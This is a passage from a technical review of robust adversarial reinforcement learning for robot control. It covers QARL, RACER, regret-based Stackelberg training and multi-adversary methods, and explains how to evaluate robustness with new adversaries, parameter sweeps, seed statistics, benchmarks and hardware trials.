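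The adversary's strength can depend on the state as well as on time. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weakens attacks in critical states, where a strong attack would leave the agent no way to recover, and keeps them strong elsewhere. Its experiments perturb sensor readings, but the idea also applies to dynamics. Zhai and colleagues restrict the adversary with a stability condition called a dissipation inequality, which requires more knowledge of the system.

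### Making the adversary less rational

QARL leaves the adversary's force alone and changes how well it aims. Reddi and colleagues add the entropy H of both policies to the game:

max over θ, min over ω, of J(θ, ω) + βH(π_θ) − αH(ν_ω).

Because the adversary minimises this, the last term rewards it for acting randomly. The temperature α sets the size of that reward. At the solution, the adversary plays

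ν(b | s) ∝ exp(−Q(s, b)/α),

where Q(s, b) is the agent's return after the adversary's action b, and the agent follows the corresponding rule with the opposite sign and temperature β. This pair of policies is a quantal response equilibrium, as in the extragradient method of Cen and colleagues.

Suppose the agent's return would be 10 after one push and 8 after another. The adversary picks the more harmful push, the one that leads to 8, 55% of the time at α = 10, 88% of the time at α = 1, and almost always at α = 0.1. As α approaches 0, the adversary becomes fully rational, as in RARL.

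QARL draws α from a gamma distribution. At each update it moves this distribution as close as it can to a target with a mean of 0.001, subject to two conditions:

1. The agent's expected return must stay above a threshold ξ.
2. The new distribution must be within a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.5 from the old one.

The second condition keeps the temperature from changing suddenly. From its starting mean of 0.05, the temperature can fall to about 0.043 in one update and could reach the target in about 13 updates. The first condition pauses or reverses this decrease when the agent is failing. On the Hopper task, the return threshold ξ was 5, and runs lasted 500 steps with at most one point per step, so the condition protects only against near-total failure. In training, the temperature fell when the return was above 5 and stayed level or rose when it was below.

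The first adversary is better described as imprecise than as random, although Reddi and colleagues call it completely irrational. Even at its temperature of 0.05, a push that lowers the return by 0.1 more than another is about seven times as likely to be chosen.

The QARL paper compares QARL with other methods on 15 MuJoCo tasks, using 10 seeds. The robustness tests remove the adversary and change properties such as mass and friction. The table gives percentage changes relative to SAC trained without an adversary.

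| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |

"Performance" appears to mean the finished agent's return against a new adversary trained against it, although it is also called "nominal performance" in the discussion, which normally means performance with no adversary.

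Force Curriculum applies QARL's scheduling rule to the adversary's maximum force instead of its temperature. It did much worse than QARL, so a gradual start alone does not explain QARL's result. This is possibly because a strong but badly aimed push lets the agent practise recovering, while a weak push teaches it little. Tuning may also account for part of the gap, since Force Curriculum reused QARL's settings.

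In a maze with strong wind, RARL converged to a poor policy, while a four-legged robot trained with QARL learned to anchor itself with one leg and move with the others. It could withstand wind four times as strong as in training. Force Curriculum also sometimes completed the maze, but the remaining methods failed in the stronger winds.

The size of QARL's advantage is less certain than it appears from the table. MixedNE-LD and CAT trained against disturbances of the agent's own commands, while the other adversaries applied external forces, so MixedNE-LD and CAT are at a disadvantage in tests with external forces. QARL's agent also received the adversary's temperature as an input. The study has no agent trained against random forces, so some of QARL's gain could come simply from its adversary being noisier. In Lee and Lee's experiments, random pushes often beat learned ones.

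### Changing what the adversary earns

The methods so far keep the adversary's reward equal to −r, apart from QARL's temporary entropy bonus. Ma and colleagues add a cooperative reward:

r_adv = −r + r_c.

Their adversary disturbs a car's acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum values. It earns 3 points per step for each disturbance that stays below its limit. Early in training, the agent fails whatever the adversary does, so the adversary does best by using weak disturbances and collecting this bonus. As the agent improves, stronger disturbances become worth losing the bonus for.

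The bonus is the same for a disturbance at 10% of the limit and one at 99%. It still encourages the adversary to aim well below the limit, because the adversary's actions vary randomly around its aim. If their standard deviation is 20% of the limit, an adversary that aims at the limit earns the bonus half the time, one that aims at 80% of it earns the bonus 84% of the time, and one that aims at 60% earns it 98% of the time.

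Ma and colleagues tested the cooperative reward on lane changes, both with RARL and with neural fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against a network that imitates its opponent's average past behaviour. Self-play with the cooperative reward had no collisions under strong random disturbances or against a newly trained adversary. It also reduced collisions when they changed the car's steering response or axle distance, though driving performance fell slightly. In those two tests, most of the other adversarial versions were less safe and performed worse than plain TRPO, so the cooperative reward was not enough without the averaging.

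RACER uses the agent's state instead of the size of the push. Its adversary earns

r_adv = −(r + R(s)), with R(s) = Σ βᵢ Rᵢ(s).

Each Rᵢ measures one kind of risk and is never negative. For the walker, one of them is max(0, 1.2 − h), where h is the torso's height. With the sign as printed, a higher risk lowers the adversary's reward, which matches the description in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*.

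The adversary's behavior depends heavily on the weights βᵢ. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step while upright and 0 after falling, when its torso is at height 0.4. The adversary earns −0.5 per step if the agent stays upright and −0.8β if it falls. It therefore gains by toppling the agent when β is below 0.625, but above that it does better if the agent stays upright, and may even help it do so. RACER trains these weights together with the policies.

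The walker's risks also include any speed above 2. On a running task, this term gives the adversary an extra incentive to slow the agent down, which works against the aim of restraining the adversary. Even so, in a five-seed test on Walker-Run, easing the attack in risky states gave higher and steadier returns than ignoring risk. Strengthening the attack in those states badly destabilised training.

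RACER's other change, which penalises disagreement between the two critics, is harder to credit. The penalty is

λ · average of (q₀ − q₁)² / (4S),

where q₀ and q₁ are the critics' estimates, S is their average size and λ is 10⁻⁴. If the agent earns half a point per step, S is about 50, and the squared disagreement gets a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The ordinary squared prediction error has a weight of 1. It is hard to see how such a small term could account for the higher Walker-Run score described earlier, so variation between seeds is a more likely explanation. Dividing by S also doesn't make the penalty independent of reward scale, as intended. If all rewards are ten times larger, the prediction error term grows a hundredfold and the penalty only tenfold.

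### A humanoid without the zero-sum reward

Zhang, Cao and colleagues dropped the zero-sum reward for almost the opposite reason in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025). They argue that zero-sum training does not guarantee that the adversary keeps improving, so the agent may overfit to a weak one. Their adversary earns rewards when the robot falls, tilts or moves unsteadily, and it maximizes its own expected return minus the agent's.

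The adversary also receives a fixed penalty for every step on which it attacks, so it must choose when to attack. When the robot walked from flat ground to stairs, the adversary did nothing on the flat ground and attacked as the robot began to climb. Attacking at every step made the agent overcautious, and its performance without disturbances fell further as the attacks got stronger. A very high penalty was no better, because the adversary then attacked too rarely for the agent to learn from the attacks.

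The agent starts from a pretrained policy, which makes an early collapse less likely. Zhang and colleagues then used a real Unitree G1 robot to compare the agent with a policy trained with random perturbations of the same kinds and sizes. Each policy made 20 attempts on each surface.

| Surface | Random perturbations | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
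| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Overall, success rose from 64 to 90 attempts out of 100. In a 48-second dance, the policy trained with random perturbations became unstable after 26 seconds, while the one trained against the learned adversary finished. This is good evidence that a learned adversary can help a physical robot. It doesn't show that dropping the zero-sum reward caused the improvement, because none of the comparisons used a zero-sum adversary. The adversary disturbed sensor readings as well as commands, motor torques and controller gains, so some of the improvement may not come from robustness to changed dynamics.

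### Letting the agent move first

Huang and colleagues change both the adversary's objective and the agent's update. They treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent, as leader, commits to a strategy and the adversary, as follower, responds to it. The agent also commits first when an engineer deploys a fixed policy.

The adversary maximises

−ρ J(θ, ω) + (1 − ρ) V*(ω),

where V*(ω) is the highest return that any agent could get against ω. A separate "oracle" agent, trained against the current adversary, estimates it. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary zero-sum objective. At ρ = ½ the adversary maximises the agent's regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. Invented returns for the merging task show the difference:

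| Adversary's choice | Agent's return | Best possible return | Score at ρ = 1 | Score at ρ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave a narrow gap | 2 | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| Leave a wide gap | 7 | 10 | −7 | 1.5 |

A zero-sum adversary blocks the lane, whereas a regret-maximising one leaves a narrow gap that is difficult for the current agent but possible to get through. If the agent masters the gap, its regret there shrinks, and the adversary has to look for something harder.

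The agent's update allows for the adversary's response. With ρ = 1, its direction is

∇θ J − ∇²θω J (∇²ωω J)⁻¹ ∇ω J.

For the earlier game J = θ² − 5θω + ω², this equals −10.5θ for every ω, so the agent moves straight towards θ = 0, which has the best worst case, whatever the two learning rates are. In a zero-sum game, the correction vanishes once the adversary reaches its best response, because ∇ω J is then zero. With ρ below 1, the adversary no longer simply minimises J, so the correction may not vanish there.

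With ρ = ½, the merging agent learned to enter the highway and move straight to the far lane, out of the other car's way. It was much more robust to different levels of aggression than the zero-sum agent or one trained without an adversary. In a second task, landing a spacecraft whose commands take effect late, ρ values of 0.4 and 0.5 worked well. Agents trained at 0.6 and 1 were too cautious, and those trained at 0 were not robust.

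Huang and colleagues also kept ρ at 0.5 and changed only the update rule. Their update was more stable than alternating gradient steps, so the order of play improved stability beyond the effect of the new objective. However, the method requires a lot of computation because it needs second derivatives and the oracle has to train until it does well in each new environment. The experiments used five seeds and two fairly small tasks.

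### Training against several adversaries

Training with a population of adversaries mainly addresses overfitting to a single adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues showed this overfitting by playing each trained agent against adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained with one adversary did well against their own and very badly against the others. Agents trained with three did about equally well against all of them.

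They then gave individual body parts very high or very low friction, in combinations that none of the agents had trained on. The table gives average returns over ten seeds. The last column is for agents trained on random masses and frictions.

| Task | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
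| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Adding adversaries helped a lot on Hopper, moderately on HalfCheetah and negligibly on Ant. On Hopper, robustness increased with the number of adversaries up to three and then slowly declined, probably because each adversary had less data to learn from. Training with random physics gave the best results on two tasks but failed on HalfCheetah, where the agent learned to do well only at low friction. With a better-chosen friction range, this method produced the most robust agent on HalfCheetah too.

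Extra adversaries don't change the agent's max-min problem, because each one seeks the same minimum, but they let the adversary's side play a simple mixed strategy. In the wind example, an upright agent facing a single wind would gain by leaning into it, so the two are not in equilibrium. With one adversary blowing each way, the agent gains nothing by leaning. Splitting the runs among adversaries also slows each one's learning, which might delay a collapse, but Vinitsky and colleagues did not test this separately.

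### What happens to the worst-case target

Some of these methods return to the original zero-sum game by the end of training, and others replace it.

| Method | Game at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Force schedules | original, once the force reaches its maximum |
| QARL | almost the original, if the temperature reaches its target |
| Several adversaries | original |
| Stackelberg update with ρ = 1 | original, with the agent moving first |
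| A2P | zero-sum, at whatever strength the rule reaches |
| Weaker attacks in critical states | zero-sum, with fewer disturbances allowed |
| Regret (ρ = ½) | not zero-sum |
| Cooperative reward, RACER's risk term, price per attack | not zero-sum |

If QARL's temperature schedule finishes, the adversary's remaining randomness has little effect. With 100 possible pushes, γ = 0.99 and a final temperature of 0.001, it can raise the agent's discounted return by at most 0.46, on a scale that goes up to 100. The larger risk is that the agent's performance hovers around the threshold and the temperature never gets that low. The agent has then trained against an adversary that still acts partly at random, so it is worth checking the final temperature before treating the agent as robust.

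Changing the adversary's reward can leave the cases that matter most out of training. Suppose an agent earns 1 on ice, where the best possible return is 3, and 6 on a dry floor, where the best is 10. Its regret is 2 on ice and 4 on the dry floor, so an adversary that maximises regret would train it on the dry floor, even though its worst return is on ice.

Reducing attacks in risky states has a different drawback. If the adversary attacks less whenever the robot leans too far, the robot has less reason to avoid leaning, and real disturbances will not weaken when it does. One solution would be to use the gentler objective early and fade it out, for example by shrinking RACER's weights to zero, so that training ends with the original game. None of the experiments above tested this.

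## Testing whether the trained policy is robust

Training a new adversary against the finished agent and changing the simulator's masses, friction and damping with no adversary present both give better evidence of robustness than the returns recorded during training. Those returns are a poor measure of robustness because the adversary changes along with the agent.

### Training a new adversary

Testing an agent against new adversaries takes four steps:

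1. Freeze the agent's weights and switch off its exploration noise.
2. Train an adversary from random starting weights until the agent's return stops falling.
3. Repeat from several other starting weights and with different learning rates.
4. Pick the adversary that lowers the return most, and measure the return against it again on new runs.

When the agent is frozen, training the adversary is an ordinary one-player problem, so the two can't keep cycling through responses to each other. The test can show that an agent is fragile but can't prove that it is robust, because any trained adversary may miss the agent's weak spot. The lowest return found is therefore only an upper bound on the worst-case return. If the lowest of ten returns is 2,400, the worst-case return is at most 2,400, but a better attack might reduce the return to 500.

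A single search can easily miss a weak spot. If each start has a one-in-five chance of finding it, a single start misses it 80% of the time and ten starts all miss it 11% of the time. The new runs in step 4 guard against overestimating the harm done by the worst adversary found. If 20 adversaries are equally harmful, the lowest of their 20 average returns will typically be about 1.9 standard errors below the true value by chance.

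The return against the adversary from training is also an upper bound, but usually a looser one, because the agent has had many updates to adapt to that opponent. In *RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) ran RARL and NR-MDP policies against their own adversaries. On HalfCheetah, NR-MDP earned 10,990 and RARL −74, but these returns are not comparable because the two adversaries had different powers. When masses and friction changed, NR-MDP's worst return was lower than RARL's on all five tasks, and also lower than plain TD3's.

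In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 432 attackers of one type, each with different settings, against each of six agents. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one agent mostly did not do so against another. These attackers falsify sensor readings rather than perturb the dynamics, but the problem of searching for a strong adversary is the same. An engineer who tunes an adversary on one agent and reuses its settings on the others will probably overestimate how robust the others are.

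The main results come from training 2,328 attackers of three types against each agent. On Walker2d, the strongest of 600 attackers of one type left one agent with a return of 4,701, while the strongest of another type cut it to 1,624. The full evaluation took about 1,400 processor-hours per training method on each task. Random searches over 7 to 56 settings never beat the full grid of 432, but the larger searches came closer. A few dozen settings may therefore be a reasonable compromise.

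Andam and colleagues also recommend reporting the lowest return, or the average over the worst few per cent of attackers, instead of the average over all of them. In their example, some attackers could completely defeat the agent with the highest mean and median return.

Testing with random disturbances can miss failures that this search finds. Zhang and colleagues, whose humanoid experiments the previous section described, tested their policies in simulation with random and learned disturbances of the same kinds and sizes. The policy trained with random disturbances succeeded 94.4% of the time against random ones but never against the learned attacker. Their adversarially trained policy succeeded 95.7% of the time against a learned attacker, although this is weaker evidence of robustness if the policy had trained with that attacker.

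### Changing the physics

For a parameter sweep, the engineer removes the adversary and runs the frozen agent on a grid of physical settings. Five masses, five frictions and five dampings make 125 cells, which takes 2,500 runs at 20 runs per cell. Three numbers are worth reporting:

- the average over all cells, which describes ordinary use if every cell is equally likely
- the return in the worst cell, measured again on new runs
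- the return at the standard settings, which shows what the robustness cost

The worst cell also gives only an upper bound on the policy's worst-case performance, since a worse setting may lie between the grid points. The standard settings need a separate test if the grid leaves them out, as the widely used Hopper ranges do.

The grid should extend in both directions from the standard values. When Lee and Lee varied the masses of a cart and its pole, most methods performed worst with the lightest pole, so a test with only heavier poles would have missed the hardest case.

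An average can also hide a setting in which the policy performs badly. On the two-link pole, Lee and Lee's method had the lowest average cost over the mass grid, 0.89. But with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, against 1.65 for PR-MDP. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, the RACER paper, summarises robustness as an average over settings, but it also maps the final return for each setting, which would reveal a case like this.

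The sweep should also include delays. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the strongest robust policies on Hopper with commands arriving 8 to 16 milliseconds late. The delay alone reduced their scores by about two thirds.

### Why the two tests can disagree

The two tests take the minimum over different sets of disturbances. An adversary can push only at certain points and up to a certain force, but it can change its push at every step. A wrong mass stays the same for the whole run, but may have effects that those pushes can't reproduce.

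A ranking can reverse even in the earlier wind example. The return is −(x + w)² for a lean x and a wind w. Suppose the adversary may choose any w from −1 to 1, but the sweep tests winds from only one side, at 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Lean | Worst return against the adversary | Worst return in the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | −1 | −1 |
| x = −0.5 | −2.25 | −0.25 |
| x = −0.2 | −1.44 | −0.64 |

The upright agent does best against the adversary and worst in the sweep. If the real wind only blows from one side, the leaning agent is the better choice.

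Something similar happened in the single-pole experiments of Lee and Lee. The policy trained on random masses had a much lower cost than the RARL policy at the worst masses, but a much higher cost under a constant force of 6. Because that force was fixed, testing against a new adversary might have changed the ranking again. The sweep is the main test needed for a robot with an uncertain payload, while the adversary is the main test needed for a robot that people may bump into.

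### The duality gap

The equilibrium gap from the first section is better known as the duality gap. It is the highest return any agent could get against the current adversary, minus the current agent's worst-case return. Estimating it requires training a new adversary against the frozen agent and a new agent against the frozen adversary. If the new agent gets a return of 3,400 and the new adversary reduces the old agent's return to 2,500, the estimated gap is 900. Imperfect training makes the estimate too small, because the new agent gets a lower return than a true best response would and the new adversary does less harm than the worst possible one. A large estimate therefore shows that the current agent and adversary are far from a saddle point, but a small one may only mean that the new players were poorly trained.

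In some games, the gap also can't reach zero. In the one-step game J = (θ − ω)², it is at least 1 for every fixed pair (θ, ω), because the game has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies.

The duality gap is worth estimating to test whether an update rule such as extragradient brings the two players closer to equilibrium. It adds little to the choice of which policy to deploy, where only the agent's worst-case return matters. Estimating it also requires training a new agent, which may take as much compute as the original run.

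### Giving credit to the optimiser

If an agent trained with Extra-Adam does better on both tests than one trained with GDA, the trial step is one possible reason, but there are others.

| Other possible reason | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The adversaries differed | use the same points of attack, force limit and networks |
| One method computed more gradients | give the other as many policy and critic updates |
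| One method used more simulation | equalise the total steps, including the adversary's |
| One method had more tuning | try equally many settings, then retrain the best with new seeds |
| Any disturbance would have helped | train against random forces of the same size |
| Varied physics would have helped | train with randomised masses and friction |

With a replay buffer, Extra-Adam computes two gradients per simulator step, so GDA with one update per step can't match it on both gradient computations and simulator steps. The simplest solution is to run GDA twice, once with one update per step and once with two. Tuning also needs care. In the comparison by Kamalaruban and colleagues, one method was tuned over 24 exploration settings and the others over 6.

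The randomised baseline should resemble what engineers already do. For a small four-legged robot, *KiRAS* (2026) varies the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.25, delays commands by up to 15 milliseconds and gives the body a random push every five seconds. Outperforming an agent trained with fixed physics does not show that adversarial training improves on this kind of randomisation.

Methods that share hyperparameters can still be tuned unequally. The RACER paper gives all its methods the settings from the QARL study, but it also tries five values of RACER's critic penalty on the test tasks and adopts the best one. In the paper's schedule, each player trains for 200 iterations of 5 runs, with up to 500 steps per run, for a maximum of 500,000 steps. A method with an adversary therefore uses up to twice as much simulation as plain SAC, even if the agents train on equal amounts.

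### How much five seeds can show

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* tests each frozen agent against a newly optimised adversary. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over five seeds for RARL and for RACER, which eases the attack in risky states. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Task | RACER | RARL | Difference | Standard error |
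|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 299.9 ± 46.7 | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 42 | 31 |
| Hopper-Stand | 190.1 ± 190.7 | 153.4 ± 111.5 | 37 | 99 |
| Cheetah-Run | 310.1 ± 27.0 | 268.1 ± 52.0 | 42 | 26 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498.5 ± 0.3 | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With n seeds per method and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference is √((s₁² + s₂²)/n). For Walker-Run this is √((46.7² + 50.3²)/5) ≈ 31. With five seeds per method, a difference must be at least 2.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and the observed difference of 42 is about 1.4. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −29 to 113, so the data are compatible with RARL being somewhat better or RACER being much better. If the true difference is 42, detecting it with 80% probability would take about 22 seeds per method.

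None of the other three differences is significant either. RACER's mean is higher on all four tasks, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if the methods were equally good. That is mild evidence in RACER's favour, weakened further by the tuning on the same tasks. RACER's lead over CAT is much clearer on three of the tasks, but CAT's adversary acts through the agent's own motors, so the two methods had different adversaries.

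Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between policies trained from different seeds. More runs per trained policy would measure each one more precisely but would not remove this uncertainty. On Hopper-Stand, RACER's standard deviation is as large as its mean, so it would help to see all five returns.

The same table lists plain SAC at 260.9 on Walker-Run, slightly above RARL, but SAC's score comes from runs without an adversary, so it doesn't show that SAC is as robust. The paper's explanation is that SAC has no adversary to test it with. But an adversary can be trained against any frozen agent, as Pinto and colleagues did with plain TRPO in 2017. Without that test on SAC, the table can't show whether adversarial training made the agents more robust to an adversary.

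It is also unclear how the new adversaries were initialised. The paper describes the test as continuing to optimise an adversary, so some may have started from the weights they learned in training. Random starts would have made the search more varied.

### What the benchmark suites show

A benchmark suite fixes the tasks and disturbances in advance, which makes it harder to choose a test that favours one method. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes the suites for robust reinforcement learning as new and not yet widely used.

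Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods, all built on TD3, with 5 million training steps and ten seeds. Each test varied three physical parameters of a simulated body. One method, M2TD3, trains an adversary that sets physical parameters directly, and gives those parameters to the critic as input. The scores below are scaled so that plain TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1 on each task.

| Worst cell | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid standing up | Walker |
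|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised parameters | 0.06 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| RARL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| NR-MDP | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.31 | −2.22 | −0.04 |

RARL improved the worst cell on every task compared with plain TD3. It beat randomised parameters on Ant and lost to them on HalfCheetah and Walker. The differences on Hopper and the humanoid are too small to interpret, given the spread between seeds. (The paper's text names the tasks the other way round, but its table supports this reading.)

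M2TD3 had a better worst cell than randomisation on four of the five tasks, though only the Ant result is clearly more than noise. So a learned adversary can beat randomisation in a parameter sweep, and it probably helps if the adversary controls the same parameters that the sweep varies.

Randomisation had the highest average return on all five tasks. Its mean score across them was 1.68, against 1 for M2TD3, −0.30 for RARL and −0.58 for NR-MDP. RARL's average return was below plain TD3's on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, so on those three tasks it gained in the worst cell by giving up return in the others.

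Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of methods in October 2026, using 273 disturbance settings and five seeds. They scored policies on a scale where a weak reference policy gets 0 and a strong one gets 100. The robust methods as a group beat the standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances but by only 5.1 under the harshest. For Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the mildest disturbances changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the harshest by 40%.

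Among methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, including RARL, SAC with randomised physics did best on Hopper when the dynamics changed. But the suite's version of RARL uses PPO or TRPO, so some of that lead may come from SAC rather than the randomised physics. Chen and colleagues also attribute the gains partly to the underlying learning algorithm. A version of RARL built on SAC, with the same amount of tuning, would give a fairer comparison.

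### Trials on physical robots

Parameter randomisation has the longer record on hardware. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reviews cases including a real quadrotor that learned to fly in randomised simulations and a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube after training on parameter ranges that widened as it improved.

In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomisation survived about as well in simulation as one trained with it. On the physical robot, strong vibrations made the policies trained without randomisation fall immediately. The simulated test of the unrandomised policy had also left out randomisation and sensor noise, so it could not have revealed the problem.

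The most direct hardware comparison of a learned adversary with random disturbances is Zhang and colleagues' humanoid experiment, in which adversarial training raised successes from 64 to 90 out of 100. If the attempts were independent, the 26-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance in the individual attempts can't explain it. But repeated attempts with one trained policy don't show how much results vary between training seeds. If each method supplied only one policy, the result shows only that one policy was better than the other, and another training run might give a smaller or larger gap.

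A policy with a high success rate can still damage the machine. In a simulated test by Chen and colleagues, a robot arm trained with randomised physics opened a drawer in 99.6% of runs but exceeded the allowed strain on its joints in every run. With a method designed for safety, the arm opened the drawer just as often and stayed within the limit in 84% of runs. A hardware trial should therefore record joint loads and near-falls as well as successes. If it compares training methods, it should test several policies from each and alternate between the methods, so that wear and battery charge affect them equally.
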